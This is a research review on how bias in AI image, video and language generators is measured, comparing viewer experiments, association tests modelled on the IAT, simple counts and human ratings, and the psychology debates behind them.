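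The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The pictures raised the share by about 7 points relative to the control group (p = 0.02), and a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task replicated the result. The pictures suggested an answer so obviously that participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. On the other hand, brief exposure could understate the effect of seeing such pictures for years. In another experiment in the paper, people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw the answers of an AI system biased towards "sad". The share of their own answers that were "sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the sixth.

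AlDahoul and colleagues report from a preregistered experiment that inclusive generated faces reduced people's racial and gender biases, while non-inclusive ones increased them. Both effects occurred whether or not the pictures were labeled as AI-generated.

A more practical outcome is which picture a user chooses. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, examined 1,110 pictures from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva, and ran five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. People were more likely to choose a stereotypical picture when the generator offered more of them. Chance explains part of this, since someone choosing at random from four pictures, three of them stereotypical, will choose a stereotypical one 75% of the time. But the chosen picture still gets used, so counting the stereotypical options is a sensible way to predict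 this harm. Making people aware of the stereotypes could lead them to avoid harmful ones, but not ones they considered harmless.

### When the outcome is itself an IAT

Sim and colleagues ran three experiments on generated pictures, with 1,881 participants. Participants believed they were evaluating a prototype generator. They chose prompts from a list, and the website showed four pictures for each. Twelve of the prompts were occupations, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. All the pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, but the researchers controlled how many in each set of four fitted the stereotype. Participants then took an IAT on whether they associate brilliance with men and friendliness with women, in which a higher score means a stronger stereotype.

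| Pictures shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects, such as books | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None | Not tested | 0.18 | Not tested |
| All stereotypical | 0.18 | Not tested | Not tested |
| At least three of four stereotypical | 0.15 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | Not tested | 0.17 |
| All counter-stereotypical | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The stereotypical pictures, which closely resembled the generator's normal output, did not raise scores above those of people who saw objects. The researchers suggest that people already hold this stereotype, so a few more examples make no difference. Counter-stereotypical pictures lowered scores significantly in the first study (p = 0.009). In the second, people who saw them scored significantly lower than people who saw no pictures (p = 0.049), but not significantly lower than people who saw objects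 (p = 0.25). The third study found no reduction.

Pooling the three comparisons with objects gives a reduction of about 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of roughly 0.08 to just past zero. The researchers speculate that the third study failed because participants in February 2025 may have been tired of news about diversity and AI. A small or non-existent average effect explains the results just as well.

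The first study is also a rough test of whether a larger count of stereotypical pictures has a larger effect. The share of stereotypical pictures in the four groups was 100%, at least 75% (usually more), 50% and 0%, and the IAT scores were 0.18, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.10 respectively. Only the 0% group's score stands out, so a simple count predicts little here until the pictures are almost the reverse of what a generator would normally produce.

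Validating an association test such as T2IAT or VEAT against viewers' IAT scores is circular, because these tests copy the IAT's logic. If their scores predicted viewers' IAT scores, that would show that associations in pictures resemble the associations of people who have just looked at them. Both sets of associations could be strong without anyone treating women worse. The IAT predicts behaviour only weakly, and seeing a series of pictures of women physicists may just make one pairing easier to sort for the next few minutes. Sim and colleagues found that the pictures had no significant effect on what people openly said about gender and brilliance.

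Guilbeault and colleagues also gave their participants an IAT. Scores were higher in the picture group than in the control group (p = 0.005), but not significantly higher than in the text group (p = 0.09). They call these results suggestive and rely mainly on the openly stated ratings, partly because the IAT scores were less stable across their two studies.

### Has anyone linked a score to an effect?

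No published study appears to have tested whether pictures with higher scores on a psychology-based metric affect viewers more. None appears to report how much adding such a score to a simple count improves predictions of those effects. Two studies come fairly close.

In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 550 Americans rate the attractiveness of 1,374 generated and photographed faces from 1 to 7. They then used eight highly rated generated faces in a hiring experiment with 570 people. Some participants saw applicants with these faces (average rating 5.75), while others saw applicants with real faces (average rating 2.99). Everyone also judged the same twelve real candidates.

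Participants who had seen the generated faces rated those real candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness than participants who had seen real faces did. They would have interviewed 72.5% of the candidates, compared with 77.4% in the real-face group. A third group, which saw slightly retouched photographs, did not differ from the group that saw unretouched ones.

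This experiment links a rated property of generated pictures to a decision that matters, and trustworthiness is part of warmth. But it compares only two levels of attractiveness, chosen to be far apart, so it can't show whether the effect grows with the rating. The generated faces also looked more polished and differed in demographics, and the researchers acknowledge that any of these differences could be responsible for the effect.

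The other study deliberately varied a psychological score, but in text. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, used 48 character traits that people had already rated for how strongly they fit male or female stereotypes. Across four experiments, 782 participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose traits that matched their first impressions. They then did the same for new faces with help from what they believed was an AI system, which recommended strongly stereotypical traits to some groups and weaker or opposite ones to others. Stereotypical recommendations increased people's stereotyping above their own starting level, while counter-stereotypical ones eliminated and effectively reversed it.

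The same circularity returns here, because the researchers measured the outcome by the stereotype ratings of the traits people chose. Anyone who clicked on the recommended traits would automatically move in the predicted direction. Still, setting the dose with a score is the right design, and researchers could use it with pictures. They would show different viewers many sets of pictures, and fit

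effect on viewers = a + b × count + c × score + error,

with one data point for each set. If c is close to zero, the score adds nothing to the count.

For this to work, the count and the score have to differ in some of the sets. If they correlate at 0.9, the variance of the estimate of c is about 5.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated (1/(1 − 0.9²)), so the study needs about five times as many sets for the same precision. Holding the count fixed would require fewer sets. Every viewer could see equal numbers of women and men, with only the apparent competence of the women changing from set to set. The outcome should be something like a hiring decision, not another association test.

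### Counting who appears and who does what

Until someone runs that study, the case for psychology-based scores depends on whether they reveal something about the pictures that simpler measures miss. Few methods are cheaper than counting. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues, 2025) used 120 Sora videos, ten for each of 12 prompts, which is about a thirtieth of the number used for VEAT. All the nurses and secretaries were women. Confident people were mostly men, and shy people were more often women. When the prompt asked for a CEO and said the CEO could be male or female, all ten videos showed men. Even this small sample implies, with 95% confidence, that the true share of men for that prompt was above about 69%.

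One weakness of counts is that they depend on the prompt's wording. Nadeem and colleagues asked for "A doctor working", and the doctors in their videos were fairly balanced between women and men. VEAT's prompt asked for a doctor's face, and nearly all the doctors it produced were men.

A count can also cover actions. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes each video as an event with an actor, a verb and a context, such as a person baking cookies in a cosy kitchen. Its 42 verbs include "bake", "clean", "fish" and "pray". Three judge models label the actor's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames per video, and the researchers combine the labels by majority vote, first within each model and then across the three. Because the prompt specifies the action but not the gender, the results show whom the generator depicts doing each activity.

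This was enough to trace a cause of bias in video generators. Developers often tune these generators to produce results people prefer, using a second model trained on human choices between pictures. Cai and colleagues found that the choices in two widely used collections strongly favoured pictures of White people and also showed a gender preference. The models trained on these choices amplified both biases, and tuning a video generator with them changed who appeared in its videos.

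Cai and colleagues also report that tuning made a person's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame, which they interpret as making bias more persistent. Some of this consistency is an improvement in video quality, since a person's apparent gender shouldn't change partway through a clip.

Their labels record who performs an action but not how well. Park and colleagues came closer to measuring competence by having people label who struggles with the taxi app in a storyboard, and this required no embeddings or trait scales. Other details of presentation are just as easy to code. *The Digital Mirror* describes an earlier audit that recorded smiles and head angle and that found more smiling women and more women with lowered heads in DALL·E 2's pictures of female-dominated occupations.

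### Asking people directly

Auditors can ask people how they see a picture. In *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), participants looked at ten pictures per prompt and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the pictures showed particular biases. An automated score correlated with these ratings at 0.51, and a version based on CLIP correlated less strongly. The automated score is therefore useful for finding prompts worth a closer look, but it is a poor substitute for the ratings.

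The attractiveness study shows that replacing human ratings with automated measures can make a growing gap appear to shrink. Alvero and colleagues compared human ratings with three automated measures, whose correlations with the ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.61. From version 6 to version 8 of Midjourney, the gap between generated and photographed faces shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations on the automated measures, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on the human raters' seven-point scale.

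Automated ratings revealed a difference that counting people could not. On the main automated measure, generated White faces scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than generated Black faces. The researchers also tested the measure on real photographs, a kind of baseline that T2IAT and VEAT lack, and found a gap of only 0.23. The rating software's own preference for White faces therefore probably does not explain most of the difference in the generated faces.

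Ratings also depend on who gives them. All of Alvero and colleagues' raters were American adults. Sim and colleagues found that men preferred a generator to show real workforce shares, whatever pictures they had already seen. Women mostly preferred real shares if they had seen only objects, but equal numbers of women and men if they had seen gender-balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures.

An evaluation led by the people depicted would go further by letting them decide what counts as a bad portrayal before anyone chooses a metric. AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL gave nearly all Middle Eastern men beards, brown skin and traditional dress. A count of race and gender would record each picture as a Middle Eastern man and show no problem, and the men could even score well on warmth and competence. People from the region would be much better placed to say which details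 are inaccurate, insulting or merely old-fashioned.

They might also raise complaints that no trait scale covers. "I Don't See Myself Represented Here at All", a 2024 study cited by Sim and colleagues, examined how users of different genders and nationalities reacted to Stable Diffusion. A warmth score can't capture the complaint in the title, because raters need a picture of the person to score. Different groups may apply different standards, so community-led evaluation is less suitable for ranking generators. But it could test whether the low warmth scores for wheelchair users in INCLUDE-BENCH match anything wheelchair users object to.

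### Where psychology has added something

Social psychology's most useful contribution so far has been to supply words for the prompts. Weinmann and colleagues took the word "competent" from the stereotype content model, but measured the result with an ordinary count. If they had used only neutral prompts, they would have found a surplus of women and missed the surplus of men among "competent" people.

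The case for association tests is strongest when the prompt names the group, because a count of who appears is then useless. VEAT found a racial gap in pleasantness among videos of men but not among videos of women. A count could not have revealed this gap, because it would only record the race and gender that the prompts specified. Viewers' ratings of the same videos could confirm or refute the finding, but nobody has reported any. Collecting them would be easy, since there are only 30 videos per group.

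For occupations, the association tests have added much less. An auditor would have learned more by counting the men among the doctors than from VEAT's near-zero gender score for them. T2IAT can score pictures with no recognisable person, where there is nobody to count. But it did not detect the gender difference that students saw between science and art, so its advantage there is still unproven.

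## Which disputes about the human tests carry over to generators?

A weakness of a human test carries over to an audit of a generator only if its cause does. Some weaknesses arise because people get tired, learn from practice or hide their views. Others arise from how researchers interpret the scores, and auditors can easily adopt the same interpretations along with the formulas.

### Unstable scores

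*The individual-level precision of implicit measures* examines six implicit measures on race, politics and self-esteem, and argues that after 25 years they still do not provide diagnostic information about an individual's attitudes.

An auditor also wants to diagnose an individual, since a generator is a single system, but the job is much easier. Someone who takes the IAT eight times gets practice and may learn to fake it, but a generator that handles each request separately retains nothing from earlier requests, so the thousandth picture is as informative as the first.

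Psychologists also disagree about whether a person's associations really change between sittings or the test just measures them badly. For a fixed version of a generator, nothing changes between seeds, so that question disappears. Rewording the prompt is more like testing a person in a different setting, and extra seeds don't remove the variation it causes. With m wordings and n seeds for each, the variance of the average is

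σ²(wordings)/m + σ²(seeds)/(mn).

Suppose the true share of men varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.1, and single pictures vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. An auditor who makes 1,000 pictures from one wording gets a standard error of about 0.10. Dividing the 1,000 pictures equally among ten wordings reduces it to about 0.035. Instability is a smaller problem for generators than for people, but only if the auditor varies the prompt.

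### What would "implicit" mean for a generator?

The dispute over unconscious attitudes doesn't carry over to generators if a score only describes images or videos. The racial gap that VEAT measured in Sora's videos can exist without Sora having any attitudes, conscious or otherwise. But Sun and colleagues call these associations "implicit" in their title, which reopens the dispute.

In *Implicit?*, Corneille and Hütter (2020) found that attitude researchers use the word "implicit" in three main ways. It can mean *indirect*, when the researcher infers an evaluation from behaviour instead of asking for it. It can mean *automatic*, when the evaluation happens without awareness, intention, control or much mental effort. It can also mean *associative*, when the evaluation comes from links between concepts in memory. Some researchers combine the first two meanings, and others use the word for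 gut feelings.

The first meaning fits a generator, but there is little to contrast it with. A psychologist can compare an IAT score with a questionnaire, whereas a diffusion model only makes pictures and has no opinions to report. The second meaning fits badly. Automatic responses are interesting in people because people can also respond deliberately, but a diffusion model normally goes through the same steps to draw a nurse as to draw an apple. Calling the result automatic adds only a suggestion that the generator has good intentions but can't control its responses.

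The associative meaning of "implicit" is closest to what an embedding test calculates. But Corneille and Hütter point out that links between "Mary", "Paul" and "love" don't show whether Mary loves Paul or Paul loves Mary. A picture often shows who is doing what to whom, and a similarity score can lose that information.

Corneille and Hütter mainly object that researchers slide from one meaning of "implicit" to another. Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, for example, have defined it as "indirect" but admit that they sometimes lapse into using it as if it meant more. Corneille and Hütter recommend dropping the word or, failing that, defining it each time and explaining why the task fits the definition. Corneille and Bena repeat the advice in a later commentary, *The "Implicit Bias" Wording Is a Relic* (2022), and suggest "unconscious social categorization effect" for what researchers want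 to study. That term would suit a generator even less than "implicit" does. Most audits could just say "associations in the pictures".

### An IAT for language models

The distinction between direct and indirect measures makes more sense for language models, which can answer questions about groups. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 a standard bias test. It correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the ambiguous questions. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a task based on the IAT, with lists of words and an instruction to write one of two names or groups after each word. For Julia and Ben with words about family and careers, the score is

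bias = (share of Julia's words that are about family) + (share of Ben's words that are about careers) − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that assigned names at random would average about zero. In one example, GPT-4 matched "girl" with five of seven humanities words and "boy" with five of seven science words, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives the maximum score of 1. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found a stereotypical association for 19 of 21 topics.

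Newer models have replaced all eight, but such scores are still hard to interpret. The prompt forces a choice, so a model that recognises the words as a list about careers and family can score 1 by sorting them as most people would expect. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model relies on a stereotype or only knows it. Psychologists have had the same argument about the IAT. In the title of a 2004 article, Arkes and Tetlock asked whether the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson would "fail" the test. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a model to score zero, because such a model might be unable to recognise stereotypes.

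This objection applies more to tests of CLIP than to tests of a generator's defaults. A generator that draws a stereotypical nurse when the prompt says only "a nurse" is using the stereotype, whereas one that does so on request is only following the prompt.

Letting a model reason before it answers can change the score dramatically. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word-sorting task 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning. These are the average scores:

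| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI they had to compare two different models, and for Llama they only added an instruction to think step by step.

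Apsel and Jones also tested words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear with positive or negative ones, such as "restore" (peace, health) and "cause" (damage, illness). Reasoning didn't significantly change those associations, so it apparently doesn't weaken associations in general. They suggest reasoning may apply values the companies trained into their models. The results for individual topics fit this explanation. The reduction was largest for race and guilt, an obviously sensitive topic, and close to zero for skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" have many innocent uses.

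The IAT puts people under time pressure to make it harder for them to adjust their answers. The version for language models has no time pressure, so a reasoning model may lower its score if it detects a sensitive topic. Apsel and Jones accept that these models may only be better at this task and still show bias elsewhere. Image generators could have a similar problem if a language model rewrites the prompt first. Rewriting might diversify the people shown for "a competent person" but leave the stereotype intact in images for a prompt that looks less like a test.

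Bai and colleagues advise against comparing their scores with human IAT scores. The IAT measures response times, while their test counts explicit choices, and nobody knows how to convert between the two. Nobody knows how to convert T2IAT or VEAT scores to human IAT scores either.

### Predicting behaviour

The IAT's weak correlations with behaviour are a serious problem because the speed at which someone sorts words matters mainly if it predicts what they do. A generator's pictures are its behaviour, so an auditor who counts the women among 200 generated engineers is observing a sample of that behaviour directly. The sample may be unrepresentative if the prompts differ from those of ordinary users, and T2IAT and VEAT add another source of error by passing the pictures through CLIP. A test of an encoder alone has much the same problem as the IAT, because it needs separate evidence that its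 scores predict the pictures.

Bai and colleagues tested such predictions in GPT-4 by asking it to decide, for example, whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The word-sorting scores predicted biased decisions better than scores calculated from embeddings did. The two kinds of score correlated at only 0.36 across prompts, but at 0.72 when the researchers averaged the prompts for each stereotype. Some of the disagreement may arise because GPT-4's own embeddings were not available, so the researchers used those of other OpenAI models. CLIP's similarities may likewise not match a closed generator's own representations.

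Each one-point increase in the word-sorting score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%. This probably overstates how well the test predicts behaviour outside it. GPT-4 sorted the words and made the decision in the same prompt, so the pairs it had just written may have influenced the decision. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions also closely resembled the sorting task. An auditor can avoid the first problem by requesting each picture separately.

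GPT-4 was also less biased when it was asked about one person at a time than when it had to divide two roles between two people. In the one-person format, it agreed 91% of the time that women should study science and 100% of the time that they should study the humanities. An audit of pictures containing two people might find stereotypes that portraits of one person don't show, but part of the difference would come from forcing the generator to choose which person gets which role.

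### The bias of crowds

The strongest case for giving an IAT to a machine comes from psychologists who doubt that the test mainly measures people's attitudes. In *The Bias of Crowds*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017) propose that the scores reflect situations more than individuals. On this view, the IAT measures how easily a concept comes to mind when someone thinks of a group, which depends heavily on that person's surroundings.

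This would explain why a person's score can change a lot within weeks while the average for a large group hardly moves. It would also explain why children's scores resemble adults', and why regional averages predict outcomes such as racial disparities in police shootings better than individual scores predict individual behaviour. Across 18 American campuses, the correlation between first and second test scores was 0.25 for individual students and 0.72 for campus averages.

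In *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism*, Galvan and Payne (2024) compare the human mind to ChatGPT. Both pick up statistical regularities from their environment, including those that racism has produced. An early version of ChatGPT refused to tell racist jokes, but when the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi asked it for code to identify good scientists by race and gender, it wrote code that accepted only white men. Galvan and Payne observe that few people would blame this on the chatbot's character, though people readily blame a person's character for similar associations. If the human test measures surroundings, it makes sense to apply a similar test to a generator trained on pictures from those surroundings, without assuming that the generator has attitudes.

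Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, reply that implicit bias belongs to individuals and that the tests measure it with a lot of error. Averaging cancels the error, so group averages are stable whatever the cause of the differences between groups. Suppose only 2% of the variance in scores lies between campuses, and researchers test a new sample of 200 students at each campus every time. The expected correlation between the two sets of campus averages is still

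0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98/200) ≈ 0.80.

The calculation is the same whether campuses make their students more biased or biased students choose the same campuses.

Connor and Evers also found that average IAT scores are highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays. The pattern was stable, with a retest correlation of 0.95, although the day explained only about 0.01% of the variance in individual scores. They considered it absurd to conclude that implicit bias is a property of weekdays. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, answer that even this tiny difference could matter if discrimination followed the same weekly pattern. They also argue that Connor and Evers' explanation is the same as their own. The two sides agree about the statistics but disagree about what the averages measure, and stable averages alone can't settle that. The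 debate continues, and the European Association of Social Psychology has invited papers for an issue on ten years of the bias-of-crowds model (*Call for submissions to special issue*, 2026).

Researchers can test the role of surroundings much more directly in machines than in people, by training the same kind of model on different data. Ghate and colleagues' comparison of CLIP models comes close to such a test. Training data strongly affected the models' association scores, which supports the bias-of-crowds view of encoders, even if Connor and Evers are right about people.

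However, a generator can exaggerate the imbalances in its training pictures, as with women engineers, and averaging over seeds doesn't remove a distortion that every seed shares. Models may also acquire biases that their data didn't contain, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report for language models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. A generator's score therefore describes that generator, and using it to measure prejudice in society would require more evidence.

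It is also unclear whose surroundings a generator would reflect. The same place can apparently leave different associations in different people. Galvan and Payne describe people sampled from one place as largely interchangeable, but they also report that in places that relied more on slavery before abolition, white residents now show more pro-white bias and Black residents show less. A generator's training data mixes pictures and captions from all of these people.

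### Do stereotypes keep their structure in a machine?

Even if borrowing the tests is reasonable, a machine's stereotypes might not be organised around warmth and competence. The best evidence comes from language models. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked three models for 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each of 1,366 terms for 87 groups. They used the kind of dictionaries that psychologists apply to people's free responses to sort the answers into 14 dimensions, including health, emotion and appearance.

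| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers covered by all 14 dimensions | 93.5% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Answers covered by warmth and competence | About 54% | About 54% | 63% |
| Correlation with people: how common each dimension is | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Correlation with people: direction (low or high) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with people: how favourable the answers are | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

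Warmth and competence were the most common topics in ChatGPT's answers, as they are in people's, but more than a third of the answers fell outside both. ChatGPT also closely matches people in how common each dimension is, and this match doesn't depend only on warmth and competence. Without their four facets (sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness), the published averages for ChatGPT still correlate with the human ones at about 0.84.

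The other correlations are much weaker. Those for direction cover only eight dimensions, so values around 0.6 could be due to chance. ChatGPT and Mixtral, both tuned for conversation, gave mostly favourable answers, while the untuned version of Llama 3 was about neutral. These models' answers covered much the same subjects as people's but were generally more favourable. This complicates an audit based on warmth and competence ratings, because such ratings measure direction, where the match with people is less certain.

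All three models were answering a question about what Americans think. The study therefore shows that they can describe human stereotypes realistically, but it is weaker evidence that they use the same 14 dimensions when nobody asks about stereotypes.

*Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) examined whether direction and representativeness (how much of a stereotype concerns a dimension) are separate in language models too. For group terms, direction explained only 3% to 6% of the variance in representativeness. For example, ChatGPT's warmth words for men and women didn't differ significantly in direction, but warmth made up a larger share of what it wrote about women. The separation was less clear for surnames, where direction explained up to 37% of the variance in ChatGPT.

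Representativeness also helped explain ChatGPT's overall ratings of the groups. The direction of warmth and competence alone explained 14% of the variance. Adding representativeness raised this to 20%, and letting direction and representativeness interact raised it to 32%. The ChatGPT results don't cover Black people, because the model returned only warnings for terms referring to them.

A smaller study suggests that the relation between warmth and competence can differ between models. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, had 97 people and three language models rate seven groups, including women, gay men and nonbinary people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rated the groups in much the same pattern as people did, but more favourably. In Gemini 1.5's ratings, warmth and competence were almost opposites, so groups that scored higher on one scored lower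 on the other. With only seven groups, this result could depend on which groups were chosen, but it is a reason to check each model separately.

None of these studies repeats the factor analyses that raised doubts about the human scales. Those analyses need many respondents. Ostrow and Lopez repeated most rating prompts ten times, but ten answers from one model differ because of random sampling, not because ten respondents hold different views. An auditor can solve this problem for generated pictures by recruiting many people to rate them, but those raters would be using the human scales, with all the known faults of those scales.

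No published study appears to have derived the dimensions of stereotypes from generated pictures instead of choosing them in advance. Nicolas and Caliskan leave models that handle more than text to future research. Researchers could generate pictures of the same 87 groups, ask viewers to describe the people in their own words, and sort the words with the same dictionaries. The share of descriptions about each dimension would probably differ from that in text. Appearance accounted for only 6% to 8% of the language models' answers, but a realistic picture of a person always shows some of their appearance, and can suggest honesty or religious belief only through visible signs.

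Such a study would also show whether representativeness matters in pictures. Americans rate nurses and doctors similarly on both warmth and competence, but in free descriptions they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. A generator could reproduce this difference by showing nurses comforting patients and doctors studying scans. Viewers might still rate both groups high on warmth and competence, and an audit based only on those ratings would miss the difference.
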